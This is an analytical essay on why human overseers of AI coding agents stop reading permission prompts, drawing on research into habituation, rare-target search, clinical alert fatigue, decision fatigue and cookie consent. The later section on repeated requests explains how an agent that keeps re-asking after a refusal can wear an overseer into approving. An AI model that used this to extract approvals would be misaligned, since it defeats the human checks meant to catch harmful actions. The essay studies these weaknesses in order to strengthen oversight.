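However, people are much less exact than the formula. For *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) recruited 150 online workers to use an experimental bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%, and how much protection a second login step would give. Only about half of the decisions were financially the best, although people chose better when the risk was higher. Past behaviour explained about 35% of the variation in their choices, compared with about 15% for knowing how long the extra step would take. Many participants stuck with their first decision.

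They also tended to choose better when protecting money they already had than when earning it. This fits the low catch rate among Anthropic's testers. But if *L* was close to zero for those testers, they should have read nothing under the model. Some still refused the dangerous command, so some people evidently read out of habit or conscience.

Redmiles and colleagues told their participants the risk, but an agent's overseer has to guess *p*. Experience helps little when harmful requests are rare. By a standard calculation that Lijo uses, an overseer would have to check about 3,000 requests, and find them all harmless, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful. An overseer who doesn't read the requests never gets this evidence and learns only about harm that comes to light. They will probably notice a deleted folder but perhaps not a leaked password, so an agent can seem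 safer than it is after a month with no visible harm.

Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate on an AI reviewer, not on people, using drafts that contained nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. In Lijo's model, such overconfidence also loses more time than the opposite mistake. With the numbers above, believing a system to be ten times safer than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, compared with 7 for believing it ten times more dangerous.

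Overseers who don't know the probability may judge by the apparent stakes instead. This may be part of why users reject plans so much more often than commands, since a bad plan can waste hours of the user's own time.

The model also treats the costs as fixed, but the cost of refusing rises if the agent keeps asking. And it assumes that someone who decides to read a prompt will take in what it says, which becomes less likely after they have seen hundreds of prompts that look the same.

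## How attention to repeated prompts declines

An overseer can decide to read every permission prompt and still stop absorbing their content. Researchers have studied two processes that could cause this. In habituation, people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Habituation grows with the number of prompts, and the low-prevalence effect grows as harmful requests become rarer, so an agent that asks permission for everything and whose requests are nearly always harmless exposes its overseer to both.

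### Habituation to warnings

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as a kind of learning. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. The next time, their brain automatically compares the warning with the model. If the two match, people rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. Each repetition makes the model more stable. If people don't see the warning for a day, the model weakens and their response to it partly recovers. A warning that looks different doesn't match the model, so it draws attention again. Because the comparison is unconscious, an overseer may feel that they have read a prompt when they have only recognised it.

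Much the same team had already observed the process with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity. In a 2014 study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and fell more for security warnings than for images of ordinary software. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance. For warnings in general, visual activity dropped dramatically after only the second viewing, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). People habituated substantially less to the changing warning, both in the scanner and in a separate test that tracked their mouse movements. A longer account, *From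 Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), covers 25 people in the scanner and 80 in the mouse test.

The 2014 study concludes that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. The scans support only part of this conclusion, because they show that the response weakens involuntarily but not that someone who tried to read the warning would fail. A weaker response needn't be harmful either, since someone who recognises a warning at a glance may still obey it.

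#### Five days in a scanner

For the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each and rated how serious they were. Twenty looked the same each time, and the other 20 varied, appearing with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers mixed in new images of ordinary software so they could distinguish a weakening response to repeated images from general tiredness.

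An eye tracker counted the points where participants' eyes rested on each image. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 over three repetitions. Only about half of that loss, 0.37, was recovered by the next morning. Participants habituated more slowly to warnings that varied, but their attention to those warnings didn't recover any faster overnight.

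#### Three weeks of app permissions

To see whether people also behave differently, Vance and colleagues had 102 students install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, including deleting their photos and charging purchases to their credit card. They could easily refuse by picking another of the day's ten apps.

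Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. Compounded over the roughly 71 warnings each student saw, the odds fell to about a seventh of their starting value with the fixed design and to a little under half with the changing one. The odds of refusing were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise.

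Of the older studies, this experiment is the closest to a permission prompt, and rarity can't easily explain its result, because 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. It is harder to rule out the effect of experience. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have concluded that the warnings were false. Vance and colleagues reply that the same was true of students who saw changing warnings, yet those students kept refusing at a much higher rate. This accounts for the difference between the groups, but not for the 11-point drop among students who saw changing warnings. About two thirds of the 32-point drop with the fixed design therefore depended on the warnings looking the same, and the rest may have come from students' experience of installing risky apps without harm.

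The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, while a coding agent can produce 71 prompts in an afternoon. Vance and colleagues caution that the same number of warnings may affect people differently when they all appear within an hour, although the pattern in their field experiment resembled the laboratory results.

#### Changed text and look-alike signals

Habituation to a prompt's appearance matters most when the text changes and the appearance doesn't. Vance and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. Anthropic's planted test similarly put a dangerous command in a box that its testers had seen many times, and they caught it at almost the same rate. The match is partly luck, since the two experiments differed in most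 other respects, but such a low figure has a precedent.

People may also reuse an earlier answer. In another experiment reviewed by Vance and colleagues, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered their responses to previous warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the risk had changed.

*The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, found that people who have habituated to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different response. Many agents use one design for every request, so an overseer who has approved forty requests to list a folder may already be habituated to the first request to delete it. Similar-looking pop-ups from other software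 could add to this.

### Searching for something rare

Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an October 2025 paper, repeats those figures and lists later demonstrations of the effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and medical images. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the threats when 20 were spread over 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were spread over 1,000 bags.

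Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the mammograms screened showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

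Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. If anything, that should have made them less careful, but they did better than in the clinic.

#### Seeing less or demanding more evidence

People could miss rare targets because they see less or because they need more convincing. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of targets that people report, *F* the share of harmless items that they wrongly report, and *z* the function that converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

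sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity is how well people tell targets from other items. The criterion is how much evidence they need before reporting a target, so people with a higher criterion miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) didn't reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

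The mammogram results fit this pattern only roughly. The radiologists gave false alarms on 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. With these rates, the formulas give a criterion that rises from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but also a *d′* that falls from 1.79 to 1.37. The radiologists may therefore have been less able to tell cancers from healthy cases in the clinic, and also have demanded more evidence there. However, the estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases. If the false alarm rate in the clinic had been 10%, the change in criterion alone would have explained the results.

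A higher criterion for refusing is often sensible when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a request contains a clue, such as an unfamiliar web address, that is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, a request with this clue is 95% likely to be harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is 2%. An overseer who pays full attention and notices the clue both times might reasonably refuse in the first case and, if the possible harm is small, approve in the second.

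This reasoning applies to ambiguous requests. A command that erases a disk is such strong evidence of danger that the rarity of such commands is no good reason to approve it. Overseers who approve one probably didn't read it or didn't understand it.

#### Feedback and mind wandering

The shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that each time people learn there was nothing to find, they more strongly expect to find nothing next time. Overseers don't learn this way whether they answered a permission prompt correctly, but seeing nothing break after an approval may have a similar effect.

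Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare the targets were added little to their predictions of misses.

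Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because some of their statistical comparisons were close. Participants also reported more mind wandering with rare targets mainly on displays that contained a target. They couldn't have known beforehand which displays those were, so their reports may partly reflect how the search had gone. If mind wandering does matter, it needs a different remedy from a high criterion. Telling overseers that harmful requests are more common than they think could lower their criterion, but it wouldn't keep them from getting bored.

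#### How well the effect carries over to permission prompts

Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed put a target in 2% to 5% of displays, and few went below 1%. An agent's harmful requests may be rarer than that. The best evidence at such rates comes from an airport-security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how rare each item was rather than how rare illegal items were overall, although players may have missed some of the rare items because they were harder to recognise. By analogy, an overseer who has learned to look for deletions may miss an unusual kind of data leak.

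The effect may not occur when targets are easy to find. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, and its researchers suspect the task was too easy.

People in all these experiments were also searching because someone had asked them to. Wolfe's participants found 70% of targets even when only 1% of images contained one, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the testers' misses, and many testers may not have been searching at all.

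### Drug alerts in hospitals and clinics

When a doctor orders a drug, the software may show an alert, for example because the drug interacts with another the patient takes. The doctor can accept the alert and change the order, or override the alert and proceed. Overriding an alert, not accepting it, is therefore equivalent to approving a permission prompt, since both let the action go ahead.

Doctors override most alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they override between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies. At the hospital in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. That is arguably worse than the 97% approval rate for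 coding agents, because only about 8 alerts appeared for every 100 orders, and each appeared because the software had found a specific problem. Many permission prompts appear merely because an action is of a certain type.

Reviews published in 2026 describe the same problem but don't settle its cause. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The comparison relies partly on self-reports, and nurses on busier wards probably differ in other ways too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, which covers alarms from body-worn sensors, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies. Some staff had deliberately switched the alarms off, much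 as some developers turn on automatic approval.

#### Many overrides are correct

An override can be the right decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The judgements varied widely even for one type of alert, from 0% to 95% for drug interactions, so they depend heavily on the software and the reviewers' standards. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

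People can override most alerts and still catch most of the real problems. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care staff accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. If those overrides were typical, staff rightly overrode 41 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode 19. If every accepted alert was also justified, they would have caught 40 of 59 real problems, or about two thirds, which is far above the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

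These judgements concern the prescription, not the doctor's attention, so a doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it and happens to be right is judged the same as one who considered it carefully. "Will monitor" is also an easy reason to pick from a menu.

#### Overload or desensitisation

Clinicians might ignore alerts because too many arrive at once or because they have grown used to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts. Acceptance of drug alerts was so low that it could hardly fall further,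 so the clearest results concern reminders. Reminders are the weaker analogy to permission prompts, because dismissing one leaves something undone, while overriding a drug alert lets an order through.

If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer reminders when they have more work, more complicated patients or more reminders that tell them nothing new. If desensitisation is the cause, they should accept a new reminder often at first and less often as the months pass.

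The data were more consistent with overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. At that rate, a clinician who received 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one who received 16.5%. The number of patients or visits did not affect acceptance. Ancker and colleagues then followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time.

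Repetition mattered in this study because it produced useless messages. Clinicians responded less when reminders repeated information they already had, not simply because a type of reminder had been in use longer. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit well with the idea that overload lowers acceptance.

The finding on repeats may also partly reflect reverse causation, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to come back. A clinician whose patient declined a vaccine in spring also has good reason to dismiss a repeat reminder about it in autumn.

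Ancker and colleagues found no desensitisation to the new reminders, but they could have missed it. They had usable data on only 46 clinicians for these reminders. They also measured acceptance by month, and if attention drops by the second viewing, as in the brain scans, most of the decline would happen within the first month. The clinicians had already seen thousands of reminders in the same software, so they may have habituated to a new one before they saw it. Ancker and colleagues also note that in another setting, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

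Evidence on the effect of alert volume is also mixed. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Hospitals differ in so many ways that this comparison could easily miss an effect within each of them, but it does suggest that volume isn't the only factor. Timing also matters, according to clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record because, as one explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." An alert about something else interrupted that task, even if they had seen no other alerts that day.

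## Whether making decisions wears people out

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. Unlike habituation, it predicts that a developer who has spent the afternoon choosing between database designs will judge the evening's first permission prompt less well, even though no prompt has become familiar yet.

The usual explanation is ego depletion, the theory that self-control and difficult choices draw on one limited mental resource that runs down with use and recovers with rest. The most famous evidence for it comes from parole hearings in Israel.

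### The parole judges

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. A judge ruled on about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, and two meal breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of requests granted fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

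Danziger and colleagues suggest that as judges tired, they defaulted to the easier answer, no. Granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. The written rulings averaged 90 words for a yes and 47 for a no. The number of cases a judge had already decided predicted the outcome better than the time that had passed, so deciding itself may have tired the judges. But the two rose together so closely that their effects are very hard to separate, and nobody measured how tired the judges were.

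Parole board members didn't notice the pattern. When the researchers described three possible patterns to 16 of them, 15 chose the one in which order made no difference, and none chose the real one.

The fall to nearly zero also depends on the last few cases in each session. The drop shrinks from about 65 percentage points to 45 when the analysis includes only the first 80% of cases instead of the first 95%.

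#### Case order and scheduling

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether it was still as large.

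Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. The simulated judge grants 36% of requests, hears cases for up to an hour and avoids starting one that looks too long to finish before the break. That case becomes the first of the next session. Grants take longer than refusals, so they tend to move to the start of sessions. With five minutes left, 46% of refusals would still fit but only 12% of grants, so grants make up only about 13% of the cases the judge would still start. Over a simulated session, the share of grants fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

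This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until it began. Even without that foresight, leaving out the last 5% of cases could create a drop of about 15 points if successive rulings were slightly correlated. Glöckner estimates that scheduling could explain 15 to 45 points, but it doesn't easily explain why judges were so generous with the first case of the morning.

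The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates it as nearly two standard deviations, and Lakens argues in *Impossibly hungry judges* (2017) that such a large effect is unlikely to have a psychological cause.

#### Newer data from the same boards

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. Two of the researchers had worked on the original study. This time the share of grants fell from about 60% to about 30%. After adjustment for the prisoner's record and other factors, each additional case since the last break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

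Meier and colleagues tested both objections. Prisoners who appeared later had lawyers less often, but the decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. If judges had been moving long cases to the start of sessions, early cases should have taken longer, but they found no clear difference in length.

It remains unclear how the order of cases was set, though. According to the original study, it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, whereas Meier and colleagues cite officials who say that the prison service set it at random. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and only about 40% of the prisoners in the newer data had a lawyer. A moderate decline over each session now seems likely, but it could come from hunger, mood or boredom as easily as from making decisions. Meier and colleagues also mention a study of asylum judges who showed the opposite pattern and were less likely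 to grant the earlier requests.

### Antibiotics late in a clinic session

Saying yes may be the quicker choice for a doctor whose patient wants antibiotics. The Hospitalist's *Ego depletion in the clinic* reports that Linder and colleagues (2014) studied 21,867 visits to 204 clinicians for respiratory infections, including types that never call for antibiotics. Clinicians prescribed more antibiotics as each four-hour session went on, in both the morning and the afternoon. In Health Data Management's *Data Shows Docs Prescribe More Antibiotics Late in Day*, Linder says about 5% more patients received antibiotics by the end of a session. That difference is far smaller than the drop in the parole study.

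Refusing takes longer because the doctor has to talk the patient out of the drug. Ann Thomas, medical director of an Oregon programme on antibiotic resistance, told HealthExec how doctors are tempted to think: "That's what they want, and I'm going to get them on their way." This is attrition-driven approval in another setting, and it can be explained without assuming that a mental resource has been drained. A doctor who is running late has a reason to choose the quick answer even when alert, and delays build up over a session just as tiredness does.

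The timing of an appointment can also change which answer is medically sensible. In *Prescribing antibiotics to ‘at-risk’ children with influenza-like illness in primary care*, one family doctor admitted to a lower threshold for prescribing on Friday evenings because it got rid of the patient sooner. Another explained that on a Friday morning a doctor can wait a few hours and see the child again, which is harder in the evening if the doctor isn't working on Saturday. The weekend can't explain why prescribing rose during ordinary mornings in Linder's study, but the second doctor's point shows that doctors who agree to prescribe late in the day may have reasons other than tiredness.

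The pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, published in 2026, found that antibiotic prescriptions for the same kind of infection showed no consistent trend over the working day.

### What larger tests found

Large experiments have found little evidence of ego depletion. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants. Glöckner reports that the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Vohs, whose earlier experiments had suggested that making choices weakens self-control, and her colleagues also found no reliable effect in a multi-laboratory test in 2021. Both tests used short laboratory tasks, and a full day's work may affect people more.

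*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) looked at full working days, using records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. In these calls, 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone, on a five-level scale. Before seeing the data, the researchers committed to the predictions that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that type of complaint, and that they would rate calls as more urgent, which is a safe answer that avoids further questions.

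To test these predictions, the researchers compared nurses during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the early shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the late shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups answered callers from the same queue, so differences between callers couldn't explain a difference in ratings. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes during busy periods.

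Neither comparison supported the predictions. Nurses near the end of a shift were very slightly more likely to give their usual rating and rated calls very slightly higher, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Before breaks, the small differences were the opposite of what was predicted.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. People probably call about different problems at night, and other clinics are closed, so a researcher who used time of day to measure fatigue could mistake this difference for an effect of fatigue.

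Andersson and colleagues calculate that their data are at least 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has the predicted effect. This figure overstates the evidence against a small effect because it depends on the range of effects the researchers considered possible, which was wide enough to include changes larger than the whole five-level scale. With a range limited to small effects, the urgency result from the overlapping shifts would provide almost no evidence either way.

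Given the margins of error in the overlapping shifts, tired nurses could plausibly have rated calls up to about a seventh of a level higher, or given their usual rating for 55% of calls instead of 50%. Based on this study, a large effect is therefore very unlikely in this kind of work, but a small one is still possible.

Overseers may also be easier to wear down than these nurses. The nurses had almost five minutes between calls on average, including time for notes, and software guided their questions. They also had to talk to each caller before giving a rating, whereas an overseer can answer a permission prompt without reading it. The researchers didn't measure tiredness directly, so they can't say whether the nurses felt exhausted but coped.

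*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) warns against using the doubtful story of hungry judges to argue for AI in law. Similar caution makes sense when people argue that automated reviewers should replace human overseers because making decisions wears people out. Anthropic's planted test is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but it doesn't show that they missed them because making decisions had exhausted them.

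### Which answer a tired person gives

Andersson and colleagues propose that taking in information requires more effort when people are tired, so they take in less and rely more on what they already expect. This would explain decision fatigue without assuming that decisions use up a mental resource.

In the earlier example, reading a prompt was worth the overseer's time only if they stood to lose about 11 hours from a harmful action. If tiredness makes reading feel twice as hard, that threshold rises to about 22 hours. An overseer who doesn't read the prompt relies on experience, and after hundreds of harmless requests, they expect the next one to be harmless too.

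When tiredness does change decisions, it probably pushes people towards the answer that takes the least effort. For the parole judges that answer was refusal, but for someone facing a permission prompt it is usually approval, because refusing tends to create more work.

The parole study can't establish this on its own, because judges had several reasons to refuse parole. Refusing was quick, left the prisoner where they were, and probably felt cautious. Refusing a permission prompt is also cautious and leaves things as they are, but approving is quicker. If tiredness made people cautious, tired overseers would refuse more requests.

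Some evidence suggests that tired people lean towards the easier option more than the cautious one. The parole judges also received about five cases a day in which the prosecution and the defence had already agreed on the outcome, and they approved every one. Approving was the easy choice, though it was probably also the right one in most of these cases. Andersson and colleagues cite research that links time at work to hospital staff washing their hands less, which is easier but not more cautious. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, although habituation could also explain this.

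The rule that tired people choose the easiest answer can explain almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which answer was easiest. Among the studies that Andersson and colleagues list as consistent with decision fatigue, some found that doctors prescribed more opioid painkillers late in the day, and another found that they prescribed fewer painkillers on night shifts. To test the rule on permission prompts, researchers would need to measure beforehand how much effort each answer takes, including any work that follows a refusal, and then see whether tired overseers shift towards the easier one.

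#### Breaks and defaults

Breaks are a less certain remedy than the parole study made them seem. The judges granted more requests after a meal, but the nurses' ratings hardly changed after a break. A developer who is behind schedule will be further behind after 20 minutes away, so time pressure could cancel out the benefit of rest. Breaks are more likely to help with habituation, which partly wears off overnight.

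The choice of default may matter more. Danziger and colleagues cite a study in which German car buyers accepted more of the manufacturer's preset options as they worked through a long series of choices. If overseers behave similarly, the default answer to an approval request should be one that does little damage.

Making refusal the default won't keep overseers from approving requests just to end the wait if refusal still stops the work. Many agents already do nothing until the overseer answers, which amounts to refusal by default, and overseers approve their requests anyway to get the work moving.

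Easy refusals can also do harm. Meier and colleagues estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole lowered the prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, the refusals late in a session kept people in prison longer and made some of them more likely to return. A person who refuses an AI agent's requests without reading them may likewise block a security update or an urgent repair.

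## Being asked again after a refusal

An overseer who refuses a request has ruled only on that request. If the agent can ask again, the overseer has to refuse every time, because a single approval lets the agent go ahead.

### How repetition adds up

Suppose each request has the same chance *p* of approval, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

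If *p* is 1%, 70 requests give about a 50% chance of at least one yes. If *p* is 5%, 14 requests are enough.

Repetition also makes an overseer who refuses 90% of harmful requests more likely to let one through. If an agent makes the same harmful request five times, the chance that this overseer refuses all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the action goes ahead 41% of the time.

Refusing also takes longer in total. Let *r* be the cost of one refusal and *ρ* the chance that the request returns after each one. The overseer can expect to spend

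*r* + *ρr* + *ρ*²*r* + … = *r* ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

If each refusal takes 30 seconds and the request returns with probability 0.9 after each one, refusing takes five minutes on average. In the earlier example, the overseer expects to lose 12 minutes by approving the clean-up command, so refusing is still worthwhile. But if the request returns with probability 0.96, refusing takes 12.5 minutes on average, and the overseer can expect to lose less time by giving in, even though the command is as risky as before.

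Refusing a request repeatedly and then approving it is worse than either approving it at once or refusing it throughout. An overseer who refuses six times and approves the seventh request has spent three minutes, and the action still runs. Anyone who expects to give in eventually may as well approve immediately, unless they expect to learn something in the meantime. Some first-time approvals may therefore come from people who have learned that they eventually give in.

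### When the asker pays nothing to wait

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced a model of such contests in 1974, now called the war of attrition. Two animals compete for a resource such as food by displaying at each other until one leaves. Both lose time, and the one that stays gets the resource. No fixed waiting time is a stable strategy, because a rival could always wait slightly longer.

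In the stable solution, each animal leaves at random, at a constant rate of *k* ÷ *V*, where *k* is what an animal loses by waiting one minute and *V* is the value of the prize. At that rate, the chance that the rival leaves in the next minute is just high enough to make up for the loss from waiting. If the prize is worth ten minutes of waiting, each animal has roughly a 10% chance of leaving in any given minute.

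This balance disappears if one side loses nothing by waiting. That side has no reason to concede as long as the other might. The other side can't outlast it and must either concede immediately or keep losing by waiting.

Software that repeats a request until someone approves it is in the stronger position. An ordinary instruction to retry after a failure can wear people down even if nobody designed it to. The overseer is also worse off than an animal in a contest of endurance, because they often bear the burden of both sides. Their own task falls behind while the agent waits, and they or their employer pay for the computing that goes into the next request. The overseer can't win by being patient, but they can end the contest by closing the session or blocking the request for good.

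### When the answers are related

The formula for *n* requests assumes that the answers are independent, which is rarely true when they all come from one person. Suppose 1% of people always approve a request and everyone else always refuses. The average approval rate is 1%, but asking a randomly chosen person 70 times still gets an approval only 1% of the time.

Anthropic's planted test doesn't show whether the one in seven testers who refused are always vigilant or whether every tester is vigilant about one time in seven. In the first case, asking those who refused again wouldn't change their answer. In the second, only about 2% of all testers would refuse the same command twice.

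Repeated requests can also change how a person answers. If fatigue raises the chance of approval by one percentage point with each request, from 1% to 2% to 3% and so on, it takes about 11 requests to reach a 50% chance of a yes, compared with about 70 if the chance stays at 1%. Someone who sees a request for the fourth time may instead become suspicious, start refusing without reading, or block the asker. That protects them from a harmful request, but they may also refuse a later version that fixes the original problem.

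### Cookie banners and consent fatigue

Websites store small files called cookies in people's browsers, often to track them for advertising. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, so visitors answer much the same question on site after site. Consent fatigue is the resulting habit of clicking whatever makes the question disappear.

People had learned to click through such requests before cookie banners became common. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. They suggest that people were used to dialogs they must accept, such as software licence agreements, and accepted more blindly when a request looked like one. A new asker can therefore benefit from a habit people formed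 by approving other requests.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments with a full breakdown of answers, which varied the cookie notice shown to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one version, visitors could tick boxes for different categories of cookies. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started out empty, compared with 83.6% when they were already ticked.

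Logs from a company that supplies cookie notices to about 2,000 websites showed a similar gap, with 5.6% accepting in the first case and 98.8% in the second. The owners of those sites chose their own designs, so the two groups of visitors may have differed. Utz and colleagues instead assigned versions to visitors in rotation, so their result is good evidence that few people cared enough about the answer to change the boxes.

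A follow-up survey suggests why. Of 61 respondents who had clicked the notice, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them, 13 out of habit and 11 to protect their privacy. Respondents could give several reasons. Sixteen thought the site wouldn't work otherwise. Fewer than 1% of eligible visitors took the survey, so these shares are rough, but they fit the behaviour of the much larger group.

People who only want a request to go away seem to give whichever answer gets rid of it. When the boxes on the cookie notice started empty, submitting the form unchanged meant refusing, and this removed the notice just as well as accepting did. If a refused request comes back, only approval gets rid of it. The same annoyance that led the German visitors to refuse cookies could therefore lead an overseer to approve an agent's request.

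Other visitors avoided the question. One respondent found the notices "annoying [...], so I just ignore them out of frustration", and some people install browser extensions that hide them. However, Utz and colleagues point out that many sites tracked visitors who hadn't opted out, so hiding the notice often left the tracking on. Hiding a request protects people only if the asker treats no answer as a refusal.

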